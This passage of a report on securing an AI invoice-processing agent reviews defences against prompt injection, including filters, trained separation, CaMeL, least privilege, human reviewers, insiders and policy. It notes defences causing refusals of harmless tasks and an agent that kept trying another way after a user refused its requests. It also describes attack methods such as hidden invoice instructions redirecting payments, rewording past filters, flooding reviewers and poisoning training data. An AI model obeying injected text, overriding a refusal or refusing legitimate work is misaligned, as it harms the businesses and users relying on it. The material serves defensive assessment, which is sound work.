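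Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more unspecified. Against PIGuard, the reworded injections worked in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where outside material supplied the details, as it would for the invoice agent, and 54.2% where outside material determined the action itself.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes other gaps. The agent's model may be able to process a language or encoding that the filter cannot, and a filter that checks documents one at a time can miss an instruction split between two of them. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that 13% of possible pairings of attack features were missing from all of them, so a system can score well and still have an untested weakness.

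Filters also flag some harmless text. *WARD* (2026) tested detectors for web-browsing agents on pages assumed to be harmless. One existing detector, WebAgentGuard-8b, flagged 11.6% of the steps and reduced a Claude agent's performance by 9.8%. The paper's own detector, WARD-2b, flagged 0.2% and reduced performance by 0.4%.

### Refusal training and trained separation

Text that gets past the filter reaches the main model, which has some defences of its own. One is refusal training, in which developers give the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and reward it for refusing similar requests. This adds no running cost, but it leaves the decision to refuse with the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

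Technical controls can cause AI systems to refuse harmless work. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model with no added defence failed 10 tasks and refused none. Adding the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 raised its failures to 20, of which 90% were refusals. A Llama model failed 45 tasks even without an added defence, and 87% of those failures were outright refusals.

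Refusal training gives the wholesaler little protection, since updating a supplier's record is a legitimate request. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent, and no model refused in more than 1.0% of cases.

Developers can instead try to make the model distinguish instructions from data. In the simplest method, spotlighting, they put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 52% of the fixed injections succeeded with spotlighting, compared with 59% with no defence.

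Training works better than markers. Meta-SecAlign is a version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in the data it processes. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this training cut attack success on banking tasks from 27.1% to 1.4%. The model completed as many harmless banking tasks as before, but that was only a quarter of them, so it had little usefulness to lose. On office-chat tasks, attack success fell from 23.8% to 2.9%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 52.4% to 28.6%.

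### Separation by design

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model processes the outside text and returns values, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules.

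At the wholesaler, the planning model would write a program that reads an invoice, finds the order, compares the two and updates the record. The hidden text could not add a step, because the planning model never receives it. The text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, but that number would carry the label "from an invoice", and a rule could forbid the payment software from accepting bank accounts with that label. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection for an altered recipient address.

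Such a rule also stops genuine changes of bank account, because suppliers announce those in invoices too. CaMeL leaves some tasks unfinished, and reports conflict on how many. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports comparable task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. On three of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 26% with CaMeL and about 67% without it. A weak planning model explains only part of the loss, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell from 70% to 40%. Ma and colleagues used the original code and rules, so their figures deserve more weight than the other paper's general description. They also cite earlier results on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

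Later designs try to recover some of that usefulness. ROPE tracks the origin of only sensitive values, such as a payee, and blocks a call if such a value comes from outside text. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 60% of the tasks, and 6.4% of the fixed injections succeeded. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before any screen content comes in, the planning model writes a program with branches for different situations. A separate check stops the run if it detects an attack.

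All of these designs depend on correct labels. If the wholesaler marked email from registered suppliers as trusted, the fraudster's invoice would get that label too, because he sends it from a supplier's hacked mailbox. The agent's saved notes can also lose their label, and Chang and colleagues point out that the agent may then treat a malicious instruction in them as trusted guidance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds a similar gap between agents. Even if CaMeL protects each agent separately, an injection that reaches one may influence what another does.

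### Least privilege

An assessor should also assume that the model has been fooled and ask what it could then do. The principle of least privilege says that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to apply it to an agent. For the wholesaler they might look like this:

| Level | Limit on the invoice agent |
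| --- | --- |
| Available tools | It can propose a new bank account but has no tool for changing one |
| Use at a given step | It can propose a change only after matching the invoice to an order |
| Arguments | The proposal can concern only the supplier whose invoice it is processing |
| Data returned | It receives that supplier's orders and no other supplier's prices |
| Delegation | A helper agent that reads PDFs gets no access to payment records |

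With the first limit, the hidden text can still fool the model completely, but the result is only a proposal in a queue, and the fraudster still has to get it past the employee who checks the queue.

The limit on data would prevent the price leak, because the agent can't leak other suppliers' prices if it can't obtain them while it handles the fraudster's invoice. Letting the agent write only to registered supplier addresses wouldn't be enough, because the fraudster controls one of those mailboxes and would still receive the prices.

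Organisations grant far more permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a cloud vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a survey of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Agents worsen the problem by picking the more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models did so more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to change this through instructions and further training. Both methods leave the choice to the model, so the wholesaler would still have to remove the powerful tool.

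Deciding what access an agent needs is the hard part, because a language model, unlike a payroll program, can do almost any job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have access to all their tools whatever the task. Somebody has to write narrower rules, but existing methods mostly enforce rules and don't help people write them.

Permissions that cover a whole tool are often too coarse to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) uses an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. The injected text asks the agent to change another standing payment so that the money goes to the attacker. Because both requests use the same tool, a rule that covers the whole tool can't block the theft without also blocking the rent increase.

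Sharma and colleagues therefore tested defences with tool calls that the agent never made. They generated 10,471 tests from 97 tasks and measured each defence's leakage, which is the share of unnecessary calls it would allow, weighted by harm. A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that touches money or another person has a weight of 27. If a defence faces two harmless reads and one irreversible payment, all unnecessary, its leakage is 93% (27/29) if it allows only the payment and 7% (2/29) if it allows only the reads.

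In one test, five defences had to allow a correct rent change and block three with wrong amounts. Progent, in which a model writes a list of allowed calls for each task, allowed all four. CaMeL blocked all four, including the correct one. AC4A, which also uses rules written by a model, allowed all four when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules and none when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Permission Assistant, which has a model judge each call, got all four right. Claude Code's Auto mode, which also relies on a model's judgement, received only three of the changes and got those right.

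One payment is too little evidence to rank the defences. Over all 97 tasks, two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the tighter one's completion rate was 37 percentage points higher. Leaving permissions open therefore does not necessarily make an agent more useful. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels used to calculate these scores, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote.

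### Sandboxes and hard limits

A sandbox restricts a program to the files, network addresses and other programs that its operator has listed. The wholesaler could run its PDF extraction program in one, without a network connection. A file that exploited a bug in the program then could not reach the payment records directly. But the extracted text would still go to the agent, including any hidden instructions.

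A sandbox controls which channels are open but usually doesn't check what passes through them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible-looking message, and the sandbox won't stop it because email is a permitted channel.

Hard limits reduce the loss when every other control has failed. The wholesaler's payment software could let at most two bank account changes take effect each week, wait five working days before paying a new account, and pay it no more than 10,000 euros the first time. A fraudster who got past the other controls would then receive at most 20,000 euros from that week's changes in the first payment run. An honest supplier that is owed 60,000 euros and has just changed banks would also have to wait for most of its money. The limits have to be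 in software that the agent's account cannot edit, or an injected instruction could make the agent raise them first.

### Attack success, lost work and false refusals together

A defence that blocks everything stops every attack, so attack results should be reported alongside how much legitimate work the defence blocks. The first seven rows of the table combine Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini across three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Ma and colleagues did not count refusals separately, so a false refusal appears as an uncompleted task.

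| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6% fixed, 52.4% reworded | About 67% | – |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% fixed, 28.0% reworded | 44% | In tasks lost |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% fixed, 33.4% reworded | 65% | In tasks lost |
| DRIFT (planned actions, checked by a model) | 2.6% fixed, 6.4% reworded | 49% | In tasks lost |
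| Progent (allowed calls) | 8.2% fixed, 7.7% reworded | 63% | In tasks lost |
| ROPE (origin of values) | 6.4% fixed, 4.4% reworded | 60% | In tasks lost |
| CaMeL (separation by design) | 0.0% fixed, under 0.5% reworded | 26% | In tasks lost |
| Meta-SecAlign, office chat (*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*) | 2.9%, against 23.8% without it | 28.6%, against 52.4% | – |
| Two stages with probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries | – | At most 0.05% of traffic |

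Only rows from the same source are comparable. Among the first seven rows, Progent and ROPE seem to offer the best trade-offs, but Progent's advantage depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them with neither defense, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model that attackers fool easily. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed injections succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any product tested on that model against those injections would appear to work.

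*LivePI* (2026) reports a better balance for a two-layer defence of the OpenClaw agent. No attack succeeded, and in a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks the defence blocked 0.11% and held 0.89% for review. However, the researchers had added seven rules to protect sensitive resources in their own test environment, such as wallet credentials, before rerunning the same attacks. Another organisation would have to write its own rules and might miss one.

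### Learned defences and enforced permissions

Filters, refusal training and trained separation are learned defences, and they fail at some rate. Suppose each injected invoice independently has a 1.4% chance of fooling the agent, the figure for Meta-SecAlign on banking tasks. After 50 invoices, the fraudster's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. It will be higher if he adapts his wording to the defence. Nobody at the wholesaler can tell in advance, by inspecting the model, which invoice will fool the agent.

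An enforced permission works the same way every time. If the agent's account has no right to change bank accounts, an attack fails on the five-thousandth invoice just as it did on the first. When such a control fails, it is usually because someone granted too much access, forgot a second route to the same record or labelled the wrong source as trusted. The attack then works on every attempt until someone corrects the error. Unlike a weakness in a model, the error is visible in a settings file, and an administrator can look for it by comparing the permissions an account has with those it uses.

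The distinction is less clear when a language model writes the permissions. AC4A enforces its rules strictly, but when Sharma and colleagues changed the model that wrote the rules, the outcome for the rent payment reversed. Buyers of such a product should ask who or what writes the rules, and whether a person can read and fix them before the agent starts work.

The two kinds of control also need different tests. To test a learned defence, the assessor needs many varied attacks and many harmless inputs, and should report the errors on both. To test a permission, the assessor can leave out the language model, log in with the agent's account and try to change a supplier's bank details. At the wholesaler, the change would go through on the first attempt, whatever filter the company had put in front of the agent.

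## People: operators, reviewers and insiders

Once the invoice agent can only propose new bank accounts, the wholesaler relies on the employee who checks the proposals to protect its money. Many AI systems rely on people in this way. But an attacker can deceive, tire out, bribe or threaten those people, so an assessor has to treat them as targets as well as a layer of defence.

People have three main roles. An operator acts on what the system produces, like a doctor who relies on a report drafted by an agent. A reviewer approves or refuses an action before the system takes it. An insider has legitimate access that lets them alter the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the system's settings. In a small company, one accounts clerk may have all three roles.

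### Operators and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. It helps an attacker who has manipulated an agent, because the operator asked for the work and has no particular reason to suspect it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often operators notice that an agent has been manipulated. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, to do with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In the CV task, a hidden note in one CV changed the agent's ranking. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

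Participants who saw a single warning at the start noticed the attack 8.6% of the time, and only 2.7% correctly identified it. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25.0%, so most people still missed the attack. The interrupting alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real product would first have to detect.

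The alert helped most when checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% on a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% on a travel booking. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

Li and colleagues report inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people for each warning in their method but 183, 60 and 60 in their results. The difference between the two stronger warnings could easily be due to chance. Chance could also easily explain the evidence for their claim that experts are more vulnerable. Part of that evidence is that 6.8% of 69 technical experts shown the single notice noticed, compared with 9.6% of 114 others.

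People also miss errors that no attacker caused. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. Asking operators how carefully they check is therefore a poor way to assess them.

Oversight can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, using interfaces designed to manipulate them. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

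### Reviewers and approval fatigue

Reviewers who face many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

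Testing people with a planted danger gives better evidence. For the 2026 article, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, since testers who click through requests quickly see more of them.

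Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised detection to just 89.6%. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic was justifying a product change that removes most permission requests, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A clerk protecting her employer's money may do better than the testers, but an assessor could not rely on her unless she did several times better.

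The automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Attackers can deliberately cause fatigue by flooding a reviewer with requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding always succeeded without limits on the number of requests, and 45% to 60% of the time with them. The reviewer was simulated, so these figures don't measure how much limits would help a real person.

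Other reviewers stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect. One such command looked like a routine installation but would have run any code in the file.

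Past approvals of an AI agent's actions are weak evidence that anyone judged those actions safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying another way.

Developers can reduce the number of permission requests, but most ways of doing so have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%, but this is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. An "always allow" button cuts requests by removing the check. Developers can also ask users to approve a whole plan at the start. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans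 more carefully, although they also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, found that the main alternative to constant requests is often an automated reviewer that users have little control over.

### Giving the reviewer enough to judge

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch an attack if the approval request omits the evidence. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to the wholesaler's case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

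In a test of four versions of the approval screen, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers used each version.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
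| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which also doubled the time they needed. Stating the overall effect cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the effect made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

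These approval rates are probably better than a workplace would achieve, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason for suspicion. A clerk may process hundreds of genuine requests between two frauds. Software also has to track a file's history correctly before it can state the overall effect. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful statement about the rest.

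### Whether training helps

The best evidence on security training comes from studies of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to obtain passwords or install malicious software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

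On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The researchers found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they clicked.

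The effect was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of training comes from the periodic reminder rather than the content.

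*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, though the study could not fully rule out other explanations. At least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point, and an attacker may need to fool only one employee.

An organisation that wants to know whether its phishing training works needs an untrained group for comparison, because its own click records are easy to misread. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Some people are more likely to click every time, so this gap is not by itself evidence that the training page shown after a click does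 harm. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues put the combined effect of a click and its training page at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

Phishing results carry over only partly to AI systems. People have a reason to be cautious about an unexpected email, but they asked for an agent's output. Li and colleagues say the operator's question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" Training people to distrust strangers may therefore help even less against a manipulated agent than against phishing. Li and colleagues suggest letting people experience a simulated attack. In their study, over 90% of participants who were given either of the stronger warnings and noticed the attack said they would be more careful in future, but the study didn't follow up to see whether they were.

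### Insiders

Training does not stop someone who means to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, name insiders among the main threats to advanced AI systems. They say that *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND, provides a threat model and defences against theft, but argue that no equivalent exists for secret changes to models or their training data. To protect the computers and networks used to develop and run AI, they call for strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect insider threats.

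An insider may need to alter only a small amount of training data to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They also describe a hypothetical attack in which foreign agents steal engineers' login details, which would give the agents the same access as an insider.

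The wholesaler doesn't train a model, so its insiders would more likely target the agent's instructions, the list of trusted senders or the approval queue. Four common controls limit what they can do:

| Control | What it does | Attack it addresses | Effect of collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting | Checks a person's identity, history and conflicts of interest before they get access | A known fraudster applies for a job in accounts | Each colluder may pass separately, and a check at hiring misses later bribery |
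| Separation of duties | Gives different steps of a task to different people | A clerk enters her own bank account and approves it | The people responsible for the steps can complete the fraud together |
| Two-person approval | Requires two people to approve the same action | An administrator secretly rewrites the agent's instructions | The control fails if both approvers take part |
| Access logging | Records who viewed or changed what | An insider makes a change and denies it | The record still exposes the colluders, unless one of them can alter it |

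Access logging deters people who expect someone to read the log and helps investigators reverse any damage, but it doesn't block anything by itself. *A Proactive Insider Threat Management Framework Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo, 2025) identifies limits on access to audit logs as the most critical control. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a questionnaire for employees of three organisations. The priority still makes sense, since an insider who can edit the log can hide their other actions.

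Collusion is easier if the first person can choose the second. Suppose one employee in 100 would join a fraud. If the software assigns the second approver at random, a dishonest clerk has a 1% chance of getting a willing partner. If she can choose among 20 colleagues and knows whom to ask, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This assumes that each colleague's honesty is independent of the others', which is optimistic for a group of friends.

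An agent can also undermine separation of duties. At the wholesaler, the agent proposes bank accounts and the clerk approves them, but if the clerk can edit the agent's instructions, she controls both steps. She can make the agent propose her own account and then approve it without an accomplice.

### Testing the clerk who confirms bank details

Suppose the wholesaler has introduced the queue, and an honest clerk confirms each change of bank account. She sees the fraudster's proposed change with the supplier's name, the old and new accounts and the invoice. The email came from the supplier's real mailbox and the invoice looks genuine, so studying the screen longer won't help her detect the fraud. She has to phone the supplier, using a number that neither the agent nor an incoming email can change. If she asks for confirmation by email instead, the fraudster can answer from the hacked mailbox.

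The assessor can test whether the reviewer calls the supplier by planting fake changes of bank details in the queue. The payment software must ensure that no money moves if she approves one, just as approving the planted command in Anthropic's study never ran anything dangerous. If she calls, the supplier will truthfully tell her that it has not changed banks, but the assessor should warn its management beforehand so that the call doesn't cause alarm.

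The planted cases should be rare enough that she doesn't start expecting them. The assessor might plant 20 over a year among about 100 genuine changes, including some on busy Fridays and some while a colleague is covering for her. For each case, the assessor records:

- whether she stopped the fake change, or wrongly refused a genuine one
- how long she took to decide
- whether she phoned, and which number she used
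- whether she passed the case to a manager, which the assessor should count separately from a refusal

The response time helps to interpret the other results. If she approved a change in ten seconds, she can't have phoned anyone to check it. If she stopped a fake change without phoning, she may just have guessed correctly. Honest suppliers will be paid late if she takes a week over each change.

Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the wholesaler's staff stop 16, the observed rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. Even if they stop all 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The assessor should report the number of cases along with the percentage, and separately list the cases her colleague handled.

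A tester could also phone the clerk, posing as the supplier's impatient accountant, and ask her to skip the check. This tests whether someone could talk her out of phoning, which planted proposals don't. Simulated social engineering like this needs consent and limits. At UC San Diego Health, employees knew that simulated phishing took place but not when, and managers assured them that the results would not affect their employment. The security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work, and the outside researchers received only anonymous data.

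The wholesaler could adopt similar terms and also rule out calls to private phones, threats to anyone's job and invented family emergencies. Someone should have the authority to stop the test, and the tester should explain it to the clerk afterwards. With only one or two people in the role, anonymity is impossible, so the promise about employment is especially important.

To assess the risk from insiders, the assessor carries out an access review, starting with a list of every person and program able to edit the agent's instructions, change a supplier's phone number, approve a bank account or delete log entries. The assessor then looks for former employees who still have access and for anyone who can perform two steps that the company meant to separate. Finally, with the owner's permission, an administrator can make a harmless, unapproved change to the agent's instructions while the assessor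 times how long someone takes to ask about it. Nobody at the wholesaler reads the payment software's log, and if nobody checks the agent's settings either, the change may go unnoticed.

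## Policy: rules, authority and legal duties

The clerk phones suppliers because someone at the wholesaler made it a rule. People can still break a written rule. A rule becomes a control when it has an accountable owner and sets a limit precise enough to check, and when a person or machine enforces that limit and the enforcement leaves evidence.

The wholesaler's rule is that the invoice agent may never change a supplier's bank details alone.

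| | Only on paper | As a control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | "The finance department" | The head of accounts, with a named deputy |
| Limit | The agent may not change bank details alone | No new account number takes effect until an employee has phoned the supplier on the number already on file |
| Enforcement | The agent's instructions repeat the rule | The payment software holds the change until an employee logs in and records the call |
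| Evidence | A signed policy document | A record of every proposal, call and decision, which the agent cannot edit |

If the rule exists only on paper, nothing stops the agent when it breaks the rule, and the fraudster gets paid in the Friday run. When the supplier complains weeks later, the managers can use the policy to decide who was at fault. But if the agent shares a login with the clerks, the managers may not be able to tell whether the agent or a clerk made the change.

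The wording matters too. If a clerk approves forty changes with one click, or a second agent approves the first one's proposals, the first agent arguably hasn't acted alone. An agent that creates a duplicate record for an existing supplier, with the fraudster's account in it, hasn't changed any bank details. The limit in the right-hand column covers all three cases.

An agent can also break the rule without any attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a careless prompt could lead an agent with broad permissions to update the wrong customer's record. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires it to build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.

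### How much an agent may do alone

The most important internal policy for an agent sets out what the organisation may use it for and how far it may act without a person. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions.

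A single level of human oversight is usually too crude for the whole agent. The wholesaler could let the agent match invoices to orders without supervision, because a wrong match does little more than delay a payment. It could let the agent update postal addresses, with a clerk reviewing the changes each afternoon. Every change to bank account details would need approval, and the policy could forbid the agent from creating new supplier records.

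Someone must first rank the actions by risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework that does this for automated cyber defence, where the lowest-risk actions often advise a person rather than change a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that more research is needed on how to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk. The wholesaler has the same difficulty, because updating a postal address can seem harmless even though someone may later send a replacement payment card to the new address.

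A policy can also set the limit by looking at combinations of abilities. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that an agent with no write permission can still leak data if it can see private information, read outside material and make outbound connections. In *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya turns a similar idea into a rule. It lists three capabilities, one of which is changing records or communicating externally, and advises requiring human approval or another robust check when an agent has all three in one session. The invoice agent reads strangers' PDFs, sees other suppliers' prices and sends replies, so it has every ability on Heaton's list.

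Many organisations seem to want such limits but haven't set them. Black Duck, a software-security company, told Professional Security that 84% of teams want a human in the loop before an agent's output gets near production, while only 30% have a formally governed process for AI coding tools. The two questions cover slightly different things, and Black Duck has a commercial interest in the results.

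### Access, suppliers and reported weaknesses

An access policy states who can give the agent a permission, for what task and until when. Without an end date, permissions granted for a trial tend to remain after the trial ends. ETSI requires organisations to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems to function, and to assess the risk of each. It also expects whoever controls the data to check that the system's intended use suits the data's sensitivity. The wholesaler could require anyone requesting a permission for the agent to name the task, and could make the permission lapse after six months unless the head of accounts renews it.

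Contracts matter because the wholesaler did not build its agent and can't inspect the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with an Italian bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, using the case of a hiring system built on another company's language model. Under EU law, the builder of the hiring system has to show that the finished product complies, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence and may keep it secret. If the contract doesn't give the builder a right to that information, the builder has little to bargain with later.

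ETSI requires organisations to carry out due diligence on outside providers, and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the standard as well. For the wholesaler, useful contract terms would include:

- notice before the vendor changes the model, and enough time to test the new version
- the vendor's attack test results, with the version tested, the number of attempts and whether the attacks were adaptive
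- access to logs of what the agent did
- prompt warning of weaknesses, including those the vendor can't fix
- a way for the wholesaler to switch the agent off without the vendor's help

Heaton suggests asking about several of these before buying, and also asking whose identity the agent uses. A contract term gives the buyer information and perhaps compensation, but it cannot block an attack, so the assessor should look for the test results the vendor has delivered as well as the clause that promises them.

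Outsiders also find weaknesses, and a vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where they can report them and how the organisation will respond. ETSI requires both developers and the organisations that run AI systems to publish one. A policy written for ordinary software may need changes. If someone reports that they got the invoice agent to obey hidden text, the support desk may close the report because this isn't a programming error. The same text may also work on only one attempt in ten. The organisation should therefore state in the policy whether prompt injection counts, and ask for the date and the number of attempts.

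### Accepting risk and ordering a shutdown

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with the NCSC and other national agencies, lists accountability as one of five groups of risk that agents bring. Two decisions in particular need a named person responsible for them before anything goes wrong.

Policy should state who can accept a risk that remains after the controls are in place. At the wholesaler, this should be someone who can answer for the loss, such as the finance director, rather than the manager whose bonus depends on processing invoices faster. Each acceptance should have a reason and an expiry date, or a temporary exception will become normal practice.

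The other decision is whether to stop the agent, and far more people should be able to make it. A clerk who stops it by mistake on a Friday afternoon delays some suppliers' payments until Monday, but if she suspects fraud and has to find the finance director first, the payments may already have gone. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, commenting in Professional Security, says someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". Restarting it can require more authority.

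### The NCSC's interim advice as a worked case

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC will replace the advice with formal guidance. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the interim advice is primarily for organisations building environments in which agents have significant autonomy.

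The organisation first decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will tolerate. It then models the threats and writes down "red lines" the agent must not cross. The NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, or only on prompts. One reason is that, during a long task, software may compress the earlier part of the agent's working text to make room, and an important constraint can be lost. For example, an instruction never to change bank details could disappear with no attacker involved.

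Network access comes in four levels. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet. Level 2 restricts it to an approved list of destinations, and level 3 restricts it to the service that runs its model. At level 4, the model runs inside the sandbox with no outside connection. Turner describes a similar scale for the computers that agents run on, from a machine shared with other programs to dedicated hardware.

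The invoice agent would be at level 2 because it has to reach the mail server and the payment software. Heaton says an approved list stops agents that read outside material from leaking data. This is true of an agent tricked into visiting the attacker's website, but the list wouldn't stop the price leak by email because the mail server is on it.

Advice this general has to become specific before anybody can check it. For the wholesaler it might look like this:

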